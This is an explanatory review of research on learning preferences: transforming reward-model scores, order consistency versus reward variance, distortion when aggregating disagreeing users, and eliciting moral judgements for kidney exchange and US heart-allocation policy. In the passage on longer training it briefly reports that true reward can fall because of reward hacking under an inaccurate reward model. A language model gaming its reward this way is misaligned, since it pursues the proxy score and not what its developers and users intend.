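If several sets of scores give the same order, a developer has to decide which to train on. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue against training on raw Bradley–Terry scores. Suppose one answer beats a good reference answer 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.9 percent of the time. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but with γ = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by ten. Wang and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference answer, which multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

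The choice also affects how scores for different qualities combine. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another wins 45 percent of the time on helpfulness and 99 percent on harmlessness. Each answer's raw scores add to 4.4. The transformed scores are logarithms of the probabilities, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. In experiments that trained a model to be both helpful and harmless, the transformed scores gave better results at every strength of the penalty, as judged by another language model.

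The best transformation may also depend on how the model will be used after training. According to *InfAlign* (2024), a developer who plans to apply a procedure such as best-of-n to the trained model should adjust the scores to suit both that procedure and the original model.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to always give a better answer a higher score, because its purpose is to help find good answers. It doesn't need to get the Bradley–Terry probabilities right. They call this requirement order consistency, and write that transforming the scores while preserving their order "won't affect optimization results".

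This allows a simpler method than modelling pairs. Developers label each answer separately as a winner or a loser and train any standard classifier, such as a decision tree, to tell the two apart. The classifier estimates an answer's chance of beating a random opponent, much like the win rates in active ranking, and the log-odds of this chance serve as the score.

Sun and colleagues also prove that if a reward model agrees closely enough with the labels, it will mostly agree with the true order. But the conditions are far too strict for human labels. Even in the most favourable case, the reward model would have to agree with at least 99.94 percent of the labels to guarantee that 90 percent of pairs are in the right order, and InstructGPT's reward models agreed with 72 percent.

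The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. They cover more than 12,000 combinations of settings, with six language models and two sets of prompts, and they used an existing reward model instead of human judges. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry model, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

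Comparing answers to different prompts also helped, especially when answers to the same prompt were very similar. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the judge makes fewer mistakes. But the simulated judge only had to compare two numbers, while a person may not know how to compare a poem with tax advice. And if the judge had been trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, its training would not have determined the difference between its scores for the poem and the advice.

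All of these tests used best-of-500, because reinforcement learning would have taken too much compute to run so many times. Best-of-500 uses only the order of the scores, so the results support the argument for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning. For example, if three answers have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, a perfect classifier would learn that they beat a random one of the other two 81, 50 and 19 percent of the time, which gives scores of 1.42, 0 and −1.42. The order is right, but reinforcement learning on these scores would produce the top answer 48 percent of the time, instead of 34 percent with the true scores. A stronger penalty would remove the difference here, because the scores are evenly spaced, but it couldn't do so exactly for every set of scores.

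Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow. This happens when reward variance is low, meaning that there are only small gaps between the scores of the answers the language model is likely to give. Training then barely favors good answers over average ones. The minimum training time grows with one over the cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it at least ten times longer.

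In their main experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward. The researchers compressed its scores without changing their order, then compared this version with ordinary reward models after putting them on the same scale. The compressed version ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. One of the ordinary reward models ranked only 66 percent of the language model's own answers correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Training on the compressed scores raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of rounds, training on one of these less accurate models worked better than training on the true reward.

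This advantage doesn't last. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward model and may start to fall because of reward hacking. So accuracy still matters, but developers can't identify the best reward model from a benchmark that only counts correctly ordered pairs. The best choice also depends on the language model, since two models tend to give different answers and the same reward model may separate one set of answers better than the other.

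### Prompts with different stakes

The size of a preference also matters when a developer has to weigh gains on one prompt against losses on another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only the ranking of answers to each prompt can always find the best model.

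Such trade-offs do occur in training. In a DPO run evaluated on 100 test prompts, the average loss fell, but 27 of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. The comparisons contain no information about which prompts it is acceptable to do worse on.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. This took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than asking for the preference alone. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less error than a model trained on comparisons, which is not surprising because the second model had no such data. The first model also scored higher on a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard. The labellers never paid real money, and a dollar is worth more to some people than to others. To make the labellers comparable, Whitfill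 and Slocum divided each labeller's answers by the standard deviation of those answers, which assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall.

Another option is to score answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights. Unlike a comparison, this shows what is wrong with an answer, but someone has to choose the weights. For DPO, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers and discards the pair if their scores are too close. For reinforcement learning, it uses the scores themselves as the reward.

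### When people disagree

A reward model usually learns from many people's comparisons, so it can favour an answer with lower average utility, as a win rate can. Suppose 60 percent of users get 1 unit of utility from answer A and none from B, while the other 40 percent get 5 units from B and none from A. The average utility is 0.6 for A and 2 for B, but if everyone answers without error, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons.

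Errors in users' answers can help here. If each user's answers follow a Bradley–Terry model with these utilities, the first group picks A only 73 percent of the time, while the second group almost always picks B. A then wins 44 percent of the comparisons, so the majority correctly favours B. If users answered more reliably, with utilities twice as large relative to the noise, A would win 53 percent of the comparisons and the majority would be wrong again.

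Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose in this way. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between two answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with utility differences multiplied by β. A higher β means more reliable choices. The distortion of a method is the worst-case value of

(highest possible average utility)/(average utility the method achieves),

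with an unlimited number of users. They prove that if each user answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 for β = 1, when a user would pick the best possible answer over the worst one 73 percent of the time, and 2.5 for β = 5, when the user would do so 99.3 percent of the time.

The proof balances a small group with strong preferences against a large group with weak ones. With β = 5, suppose that for 20 percent of users, answer *a* has a utility of 1 and every other answer has a utility of 0. For the remaining 80 percent, *a* has a utility of 0 and every other answer has a utility of 0.1. When *a* is compared with another answer, the minority nearly always picks *a*, and the majority picks the other answer only 62 percent of the time, so every comparison splits about 50–50. No method can tell from these results which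 answer is *a*, although its average utility is 0.2 and that of every other answer is 0.08.

Standard training can do much worse than this limit. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, it produces a model that gives the answer with the highest win rate. The distortion is then at least about β for large β and at most the square of the limit. When the model must stay close to the original, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

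To see why, suppose β = 5 and there are three answers. For 97 percent of users, *a* has a utility of 0.2, *b* has 0 and *c* has 1. For the other 3 percent, *b* has a utility of 1 and the other two have 0. In direct comparisons, *a* beats *b* 71 percent of the time, but *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does, 3.6 percent of the time against 3.2 percent. If *a* and *b* are each compared with *c* 200 times as often as with each other, the reward model fits mainly the comparisons with *c* and scores *b* above *a*. This would be harmless if the language model could learn to answer *c*. But if the original model almost never gives that answer, the limit on drift prevents the trained model from giving it often, and the choice is between *a* and *b*. Training then favours *b*, with an average utility of 0.03, over *a*, with 0.19.

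This case arises only when the compared answers differ greatly from those the model usually gives. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from its own earlier versions. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the compared answers exactly match the model's usual ones.

Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative to giving each answer a score. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time. This mix must at least tie with the one that has the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues use that fact to prove that the method's distortion never exceeds (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is the lowest limit any method can guarantee from one comparison per user.

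### What one or two answers per person reveal

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result under different assumptions. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, and that researchers can ask about any combination of feature differences. One comparison per person is then enough to find the answer with the highest average utility.

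Each person says yes or no to a random direction, meaning a random set of feature differences between two answers. The method then averages the directions, counting each no as zero. If one person answered many such questions, this average would point in the direction of their weights. Across a population, it points in the direction of the average weights, even if each person answers only once.

Suppose A has one more unit of feature 1 than B and the same amount of feature 2. Sixty percent of people have weights of 0.2 and 0.98 on the two features, and 40 percent have weights of −1 and 0. The first group slightly prefers A and the second strongly prefers B, so A again wins 60 percent of direct comparisons. The difference in strength shows up in answers to other questions. The first group switches to B if B has 0.21 more units of feature 2, while no amount of feature 2 would make the second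 group prefer A. The average weight on feature 1 is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.28, so B is better on average.

This doesn't contradict Gölz and colleagues, because most users in their example care little about any of the answers. The rule that everyone's squared weights add up to 1 excludes such people. In effect, it gives everyone the same total strength of preference, so how much someone cares about one feature is inferred from how much they care about the others.

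Even under these assumptions, one comparison per person can't reveal how much people disagree. If two halves of the population have exactly opposite weights, every comparison splits them 50–50, whatever the weights are. All answers then have an average utility of zero, but some leave everyone indifferent while others please one half and upset the other. A developer who wants to avoid divisive answers can't identify them from these comparisons.

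Asking each person for two comparisons solves this problem, because a person's two replies are related. In the divided population, people who say yes to one question will also tend to say yes to a similar one. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons each are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given enough people. Asking each person a single question about whether they strongly prefer one answer is also enough, for almost any definition of "strongly". But the two-comparison method works only if the dataset records which replies came from the same person, and preference datasets usually don't. It also requires custom pairs of answers to compare, which are as hard to write here as for binary search.

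Even a perfect estimate of the average doesn't help a developer satisfy people who want different things. Suppose half the users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other half get the reverse. Any fixed mix of the two answers gives an average utility of 0.5, while giving each user their preferred answer gives 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to models that know which groups a user belongs to, for example from their settings. With one comparison per user, its method achieves the limit of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. The number of users needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

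They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and used other ratings to measure utility. For the group that fared worst, the best fixed mix of coffees would have been 28 percent better than the result of ordinary Nash learning, but only 8 percent better than that of the new method. When nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, the loss can shrink almost to zero, because the method then only has to find that favourite.

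## Moral judgements about who should get a kidney

The methods described so far assume that people already have preferences, which their answers reveal. This assumption is less certain for moral questions that most people have never had to decide. Someone who is asked which of two patients should get the only available kidney may answer differently next week, or may reason in a way that no set of weights can express.

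### From pairs of patients to a matching

Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. A kidney exchange lets these pairs swap donors. An algorithm looks for the swaps that allow the most transplants, and several sets of swaps may tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used people's moral judgements to break these ties in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020).

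The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes of patients should count. The most common answers were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. The researchers gave each attribute two values, which makes eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. Another 289 people then judged every pair once.

The researchers fitted two versions of the Bradley–Terry model. One gives every profile its own strength, and the other uses a weighted sum of the three attributes.

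| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other illness | Separate strengths | Weighted sum | Evenly spaced |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.291 | 0.999 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 0.103 | 0.132 | 0.998 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 0.070 | 0.089 | 0.997 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.996 |
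| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.995 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.994 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.993 |

(The original table seems to list the weighted-sum strengths against the wrong profiles. The order here is consistent with the model.)

In the weighted-sum version, being 70 instead of 30 lowers a patient's utility by 2.4, heavy drinking by 2.0 and skin cancer by 1.2. These three numbers nearly reproduce the eight separate strengths, so a weighted sum describes the group's choices well.

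The first profile is more than four times as strong as the second. Freedman and colleagues point out that this ratio reflects how rarely people reject the first patient and doesn't mean that saving this patient is four times as important. For this reason, and because nobody compared saving two patients with saving three, they used the strengths only to choose among solutions with the maximum number of transplants.

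In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62 percent of pairs found a match with or without the priorities. Patients of every profile had about the same chance of a match without the priorities, but with them, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. The priorities mainly affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

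Replacing the strengths with the evenly spaced weights in the last column made almost no difference, although in principle it could have. Suppose one solution saves the patients ranked first and last, and another saves those ranked second and third. The first solution scores higher with the separate strengths, by 1.003 to 0.339, but the second scores higher with the evenly spaced weights, by 1.997 to 1.993. Such cases must have been rare in the simulations or have cancelled out, so the order of the eight profiles was nearly all that mattered for this exchange. A real exchange would distinguish more than two ages, and there would soon be too many profiles to rank directly, so weights would be useful if people have them.

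### Asking the same question up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answers on different days. In two studies, participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. Six pairs appeared in every session (twice per session in the second study), with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled. The analysis covers the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

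For each pair, the researchers measured how often a person gave their own most common answer. In the second study this was at least 99 percent for the three pairs meant to be easy, and 86 to 88 percent for the three meant to be hard. People therefore departed from their usual answer to a hard pair 12 to 14 percent of the time. In the first study, only one pair clearly divided people, and the rate was 10 percent. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 percent, but no pair in the tables reaches 15.)

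Someone who departs from their usual answer 14 percent of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24 percent of the time. This is still far from random, because they give their usual answer 86 percent of the time, while someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would give their most common answer about 59 percent of the time.

Haste does not seem to be why people changed their answers. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. Answers split 53 to 47. People took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer, and 9.1 seconds otherwise. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, because one of the easy pairs also differed on all five features.

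Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and found that, for the hard pairs, stability rose with the estimated utility gap between the patients (a correlation of 0.43), as a random utility model predicts. As in the binary search for weights, the most informative questions are the near ties, which people answer least reliably.

The researchers also fitted a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to each session and compared the models' predictions on all 5.76 million possible pairs. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80 percent of pairs. When a fixed rule answered the same questions without error, the models fitted to its answers agreed on 89 percent, so about half of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to fit the models precisely. The researchers take the remaining gap as evidence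 that people changed how they decided, but someone with constant weights who made random errors would also produce a gap.

Models of two different people agreed on 73 percent of pairs, so people seem to differ from their earlier selves almost as much as from one another. However, the comparison is uneven because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, which gave them up to ten times as much data.

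### How people explain their choices

Interviews give some idea of what a model would have to capture. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people in the United States to talk through three pairs each, including two that Boerstler and colleagues had found unstable.

Ten participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature non-linearly. One considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, reasoning that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Some counted waiting time only from about five years, after hearing that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. Two thought dependants mattered only if they or the patient were young, so the weight on one feature depended on another.

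A weighted sum of the original features can't represent these rules, but some of them still produce a consistent ranking. Suppose someone counts having any dependants, however many, as much as eight extra years of life. An analyst will infer eight years per dependant from comparing patients with none and one, but four from comparing patients with none and two. Neither weight is right, but the person can still rank every patient. A weighted sum will work again if the analyst replaces the number of dependants with a yes-or-no feature.

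Other participants ignored small differences, which can do more harm. One looked first at years of life gained and considered dependants only if the years were close, say less than five years apart.

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

The person chooses A over B and B over C, because the patients in each pair would gain a similar number of years and the chosen one has more dependants. But the person chooses C over A, because C would gain eight more years. No ranking or utility function fits this cycle, although the person would give the same three answers every day. Finding the cycle requires asking about all three pairs, since repeating a question would only produce the same answer.

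People's explanations may not describe how they decided. Many participants said that adding up weighted features came closest to their approach, although they couldn't give exact weights. Four changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. For such people, the questions may help form the preferences they are meant to measure.

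### When choosing the questions stops helping

Active elicitation uses earlier answers to choose the next question, so unreliable answers can also lead to poor questions. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested this on simulated people. They compared random questions with two active methods. One picks the pair closest to a predicted tie, and the other is a Bayesian method that picks the pair with the highest information gain. All three fitted linear weights to at most 50 answers, then predicted 1,000 new ones.

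| Simulated person | Bayesian method compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Changes weights midway, five features | Often better again within 10 to 20 questions |
| Changes weights after 20 or 30 questions, ten features | Often no better, sometimes worse |
| Follows a decision tree, few features | No better, sometimes worse |
| Follows a decision tree, many features | Slightly better after 30 questions |
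| Has a few interactions between features | Better after 30 questions |
| Has fixed weights but makes random errors | Better, even with large errors |
| Has weights that vary from question to question | No better unless the variation is small |

Midway through, some of the simulated people dropped all but one feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and others switched to entirely new weights. Both active methods did better than random questions before the change, but afterwards they still relied on answers that no longer applied. Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding early answers or giving them less weight, but an analyst would have to know that the early answers are unstable.

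A decision tree might give priority to patients under 50 and otherwise ignore age. A linear model can only approximate this, so extra information about its best-fitting weights doesn't help much. The Bayesian method also lost its advantage when the person used many features that the model left out.

The last two rows of the table show the effects of different kinds of noise. If d is the list of differences between two patients' features, a person with fixed weights w and random errors ε chooses the first patient when

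w·d + ε > 0,

while a person whose weights vary by a random amount η chooses that patient when

(w + η)·d > 0.

Here w·d means the sum of each weight times its difference. Doubling all the differences makes the first person's answers more reliable but has no effect on the second person's, because it also doubles the effect of the noise. Both kinds of noise make near ties unstable, so the instability found with repeated questions doesn't show which kind real people have. Asking about the same trade-off on a small and a large scale would help distinguish them.

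### Letting people say they cannot decide

When people are forced to choose between two patients, their answers don't show whether they were sure. In *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), 62 people could either choose a patient or say that a coin flip should decide who gets the kidney, while 60 others had to choose a patient. Both groups answered the same 15 questions. The first group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers.

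Many people who chose to flip a coin apparently leaned towards one patient but didn't want to decide. In the group that had to choose a patient, 83 percent of votes went to the more popular one. In the group that could choose the coin, the figure was 77 percent when each flip counted as half a vote for each patient, and 89 percent when the researchers left flips out. If choosing the coin meant that the two patients were equal, the half-vote figure should have matched the 83 percent from the forced group. If the two groups had similar views, about 70 percent of the flips would have become votes for the more popular patient under a forced choice.

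McElfresh and colleagues turn several possible reasons for indecision into models. People may choose the coin because the patients seem equally deserving, because both seem very deserving, or because neither is better in every respect. In the first of these models, the probabilities of choosing A, B and the coin are proportional to

exp(u(A) − u(B)), exp(u(B) − u(A)) and exp(λ),

where a higher λ means more indecision. With λ = 1, a person chooses the coin 55 percent of the time if the utilities differ by 0.5, and 12 percent of the time if they differ by 3.

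In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish indifference from conflict by adding up the reasons for each option separately. Suppose someone's priorities give 0.4 points in favour of patient A and 0.3 in favour of B. A leads by only 0.1 out of a total of 0.7, so the person may feel torn. If the points are instead 0.04 for A and 0.01 for B, neither choice matters much to them. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the lead, so it treats both cases as near ties. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 kidney interview transcripts.

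They also simulated how much a program could learn from reports of indecision. When indecision was moderately common, a program using these reports had an error in the weights of 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. Discarding the undecided answers raised the error to 0.34. Even when the simulated people were never undecided and answered exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts, the error was 0.16. Reports of indecision are more informative because they show that the weights are close to a boundary, whereas an ordinary answer shows only which side they are on. Asking whether the person was torn or indifferent added almost nothing.

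These simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, but real people might use the undecided option to avoid thinking. When indecision was extremely common in the simulations, the program learned faster from forced Bradley–Terry answers.

### Preferences about the whole policy

Even a confident answer about two patients may not show what someone wants from the policy as a whole. Flanigan and Si give an example with two goods and two recipients, which also works with two kidneys and two groups of patients. Suppose a person mainly wants each group to get one kidney. When they are asked who should get the first, that wish gives them no reason to favour either group unless they know who gets the second. If they also slightly favour group A because a relative belongs to it, every answer will favour A.

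Suppose the person puts 99 percent of the weight on equality and 1 percent on family. One kidney for each group is then worth 0.995, and two for A are worth only 0.01. An analyst would still conclude that A should get both kidneys. Even unlimited answers can't correct this mistake, because a person who cared only about family would favour A in the same pairs.

Similarly, someone could choose the 30-year-old in every pair and still object to a policy that gives older patients a much lower chance of getting a kidney. A related objection, which also arises in heart transplant policy, is that people should judge outcomes rather than patients.

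Flanigan and Si therefore propose asking people to name their priorities, such as "save the most years of life" or "let no group fall far behind". A program would turn each priority into a score for the whole policy and estimate the weights from the person's comparisons. People could also be asked to explain their answers, and the program could add any new priorities they mention. Flanigan and Si have not tested this method. Turning words into scores is hard, since "far behind" could mean many things. In cases like the two kidneys, the method would identify equality as a priority, but measuring how much it matters to the person would still require another kind of question.

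### Wrong weights and good choices

Inaccurate weights can still lead to good decisions. Flanigan and Si simulated people who were undecided but had to choose anyway, then fitted a model that ignored indecision. The learned weights were off by 14 to 24 percent of the maximum possible error. The table shows how much utility the resulting choices lost, as a share of the utility at stake.

| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
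|---|---:|---:|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

On average, the choices were nearly as good as those made with the true weights. Real answers also provide some support, since the random forests of Boerstler and colleagues reproduced about 90 percent of each person's choices. A small average loss would be good enough for recommending films, but in kidney allocation, good decisions in other cases don't compensate a patient who misses out on a kidney because of a large error.

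When there are only a few profiles, ranking them directly avoids errors in the weights. The eight separate strengths in the kidney exchange, for example, would be just as valid if age and drinking interacted. But direct ranking doesn't solve the problem of people changing their answers. If someone prefers one patient on Monday and the other on Friday, asking more questions can reveal how often they choose each, but not which answer is right.

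A group's ranking is less sensitive to such changes if they are random. One of the closest contests between neighbouring profiles in the kidney exchange was between the 30-year-old who drank heavily and the 70-year-old who rarely drank, both otherwise healthy. The fitted strengths imply that 60 percent of people would choose the younger patient. If everyone departed from their usual answer 14 percent of the time, a true majority of 64 percent would appear as 60 percent, and the order would stay the same. If people instead tended to care less about drinking the longer they thought about it, the group's ranking could change as well. Freedman and colleagues asked each person about each pair only once, so their data can't show whether this would happen.

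## Learning weights to design a heart transplant policy

People can rank eight kinds of kidney patient directly, but a national transplant policy has too many possible results for that. Every policy produces a different mix of lives saved, waiting times and fairness, and nobody has tried most of them. A program that searches for the best policy needs a formula that can score any mix. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues learned such a formula from pairwise comparisons, then used it to design a policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States.

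### Asking about results instead of patients

The current US policy sorts adult candidates into 68 tiers by medical urgency, blood type and distance from the donor, then ranks them by waiting time within each tier. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the policy, has been developing a replacement that would score each candidate with a weighted sum of attributes. To help set the weights, OPTN used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, asking the public to compare attributes two at a time.

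*Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (Messick, 2024) reports the 702 responses. Medical urgency received 37 percent of the weight, being a child 24 percent, having once donated an organ 14 percent, good prospects after the transplant about 6 percent, and being close to the donor about 3 percent. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, had paused work on the new system by July 2025 (OPTN, 2025), and it is still on hold. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) explains that the agency first wants to fix problems with organs that go to patients out of the official order.

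Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions mix up means and ends. Someone who wants fewer people to die while waiting has to guess how many points for urgency would achieve that. Messick's report contains two examples. Committee members thought the public's weight on closeness might be too low to make allocation more efficient. For lungs, a committee gave children a weight of 20 percent because simulations showed that this would probably achieve the transplant rate it wanted and that a higher weight would add little. A member of the public comparing "a child" with "a nearby patient" can't know what effect a given weight would have.

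Zilberstein and colleagues therefore ask about the results of a whole policy, much as Flanigan and Si proposed, and let a program find the rules that produce them. With the help of clinical experts, they chose six outcomes:

- the average number of life years gained per donor heart, compared with staying on the waiting list
- the share of candidates without a transplant who survive for a year after joining the list
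- the share of candidates who get a heart within a year
- the transplant rate for candidates from economically distressed communities
- the transplant rate for candidates who are hard to match, because they have blood type O or antibodies against many donors
- the average distance a heart travels.

In one sample question, policy B gains 0.7 more life years per heart than policy A and leads to 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But 55 fewer transplants a year go to people from distressed communities. Participants can choose A, B or "too close to call".

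### Why a weighted sum?

The program scales each outcome from 0 to 1 and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the six numbers. Raising survival from 50 to 60 percent therefore counts as much as raising it from 90 to 100 percent.

The researchers justify this assumption by the number of questions it saves. If we know only that people prefer more of each good outcome, the number of questions needed to find the best profile for a group can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Their proof uses profiles that score equally well on half the outcomes and zero on the rest. Two people each accept some of these profiles, and we can't infer from their answer about one whether they accept another, so finding a profile that both accept can require asking about nearly every one. There are 184,756 such profiles with 20 outcomes but only 20 with six, so the argument is weaker for the heart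 study than for problems with more outcomes.

Linear utilities also require a minimum number of questions, by the same counting argument as for sorting, except that each question now has three possible answers. To estimate the utility of every profile to within ε, the answers must distinguish at least on the order of (1/ε)^(d − 1) sets of weights, where d is the number of outcomes. Apart from a constant, the number of questions q must therefore satisfy

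q ≥ (d − 1) × log₃(1/ε).

For six outcomes and an error of 0.05, the right-hand side is about 14.

### Cutting, then sieving

In the first phase, each answer eliminates the weights that contradict it, as in robust ordinal regression. The program finds a central point among the remaining weights and builds two profiles that would be equally good at that point. The profiles differ in the direction in which the remaining weights seem most uncertain, so either answer eliminates a useful share of them. To allow for small mistakes, the program keeps weights that contradict an answer by up to 0.01 units of utility. This phase progresses quickly at first but can stall before reaching high precision, so it ends after at most 30 questions.

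The second phase adapts a method from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) for finding only the best option, such as the cheapest of many permitted combinations of n items. They proved that the number of comparisons needed grows roughly with n², however many combinations there are.

Zilberstein and colleagues turn the search for a person's weights into a search for their favourite profile. They scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, and consider only profiles whose squared values also add up to 1. The favourite profile then consists of the same numbers as the weights. Suppose there are two outcomes, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The profile (0.8, 0.6) has a utility of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, compared with 0.96 for (0.6, 0.8) and 0.8 for (1, 0).

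The program starts with millions of candidate profiles. In each round it draws a small random sample, has the person sort it through pairwise comparisons, and works out which other profiles can't be the favourite. For example, if someone prefers (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8), then

0.2w₁ − 0.2w₂ > 0,

so w₁ is greater than w₂. The profile (0.8, 0.6) must then also be better than (0.28, 0.96), because the difference between them is

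0.52w₁ − 0.36w₂ = 1.8 × (0.2w₁ − 0.2w₂) + 0.16w₁.

The program eliminates (0.28, 0.96) without asking about it. If the sample is large enough, each round eliminates at least half the remaining candidates on average. The cuts from the first phase speed up the elimination because they rule out every profile that can't beat the current favourite under any remaining weights.

If all the answers are correct, the final weights are within ε of the true ones, and the expected number of questions in the second phase is at most on the order of

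d² × log²(1/ε) × log(d log(1/ε)).

For six outcomes and an error of 0.05, this is about 930 before including any constant, so we can't infer much from it about how many questions people will face in practice.

Errors in the answers can also grow. In the example, the program multiplies the first comparison by 1.8, so a mistake of 0.01 units in that answer could become 0.018 in the conclusion. A longer chain of reasoning can multiply mistakes much more, so the program caps the sum of the multipliers at 4. With this cap, the limit on the number of questions no longer automatically applies.

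### Simulated comparisons with other methods

The researchers first tested the methods on simulated people with six outcomes, using 20 random sets of weights for each level of precision. Random questions did not reach the target within 250 queries. Sieving alone took more than 100 queries at high precision, and cutting alone took up to about 50. The combined method needed fewer queries than either of these or a version of minimax regret adapted to estimate weights. It needed about as many as the binary search of Ge and colleagues, which is close to the theoretical minimum.

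The combined method's advantage over binary search appeared when the simulated people made mistakes. To simulate these mistakes, the researchers added a random amount of up to 0.1 units to each comparison. The combined method's error was then about 30 percent lower than binary search's, but it still reached 0.35, seven times the target of 0.05.

### Twenty-six participants

The researchers then sent the survey to members of academic communities. The 26 people who completed it answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The researchers excluded another 22 people, who quit after an average of 8.3 questions. People who found the trade-offs confusing or objectionable were probably more likely to quit, so the results may make the task look easier than it is. Those who finished were also not typical of the public, since 14 had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in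 the Northeast.

Each participant then answered ten more questions, chosen at random. The learned weights predicted 75.8 percent of these answers, or 80.0 percent excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers.

Some of the errors were larger than the method's guarantee allows. If the weights were within 0.05 of the truth and the answers were correct, no answer could contradict the learned utilities by more than about 0.07 units. But 6.4 percent of the clear preferences contradicted them by more than 0.1. Either some answers were mistakes, or some people's preferences don't fit a weighted sum, or the weights were less accurate than intended. Asking some questions twice would have helped distinguish these explanations, since people often change their answers to hard moral questions.

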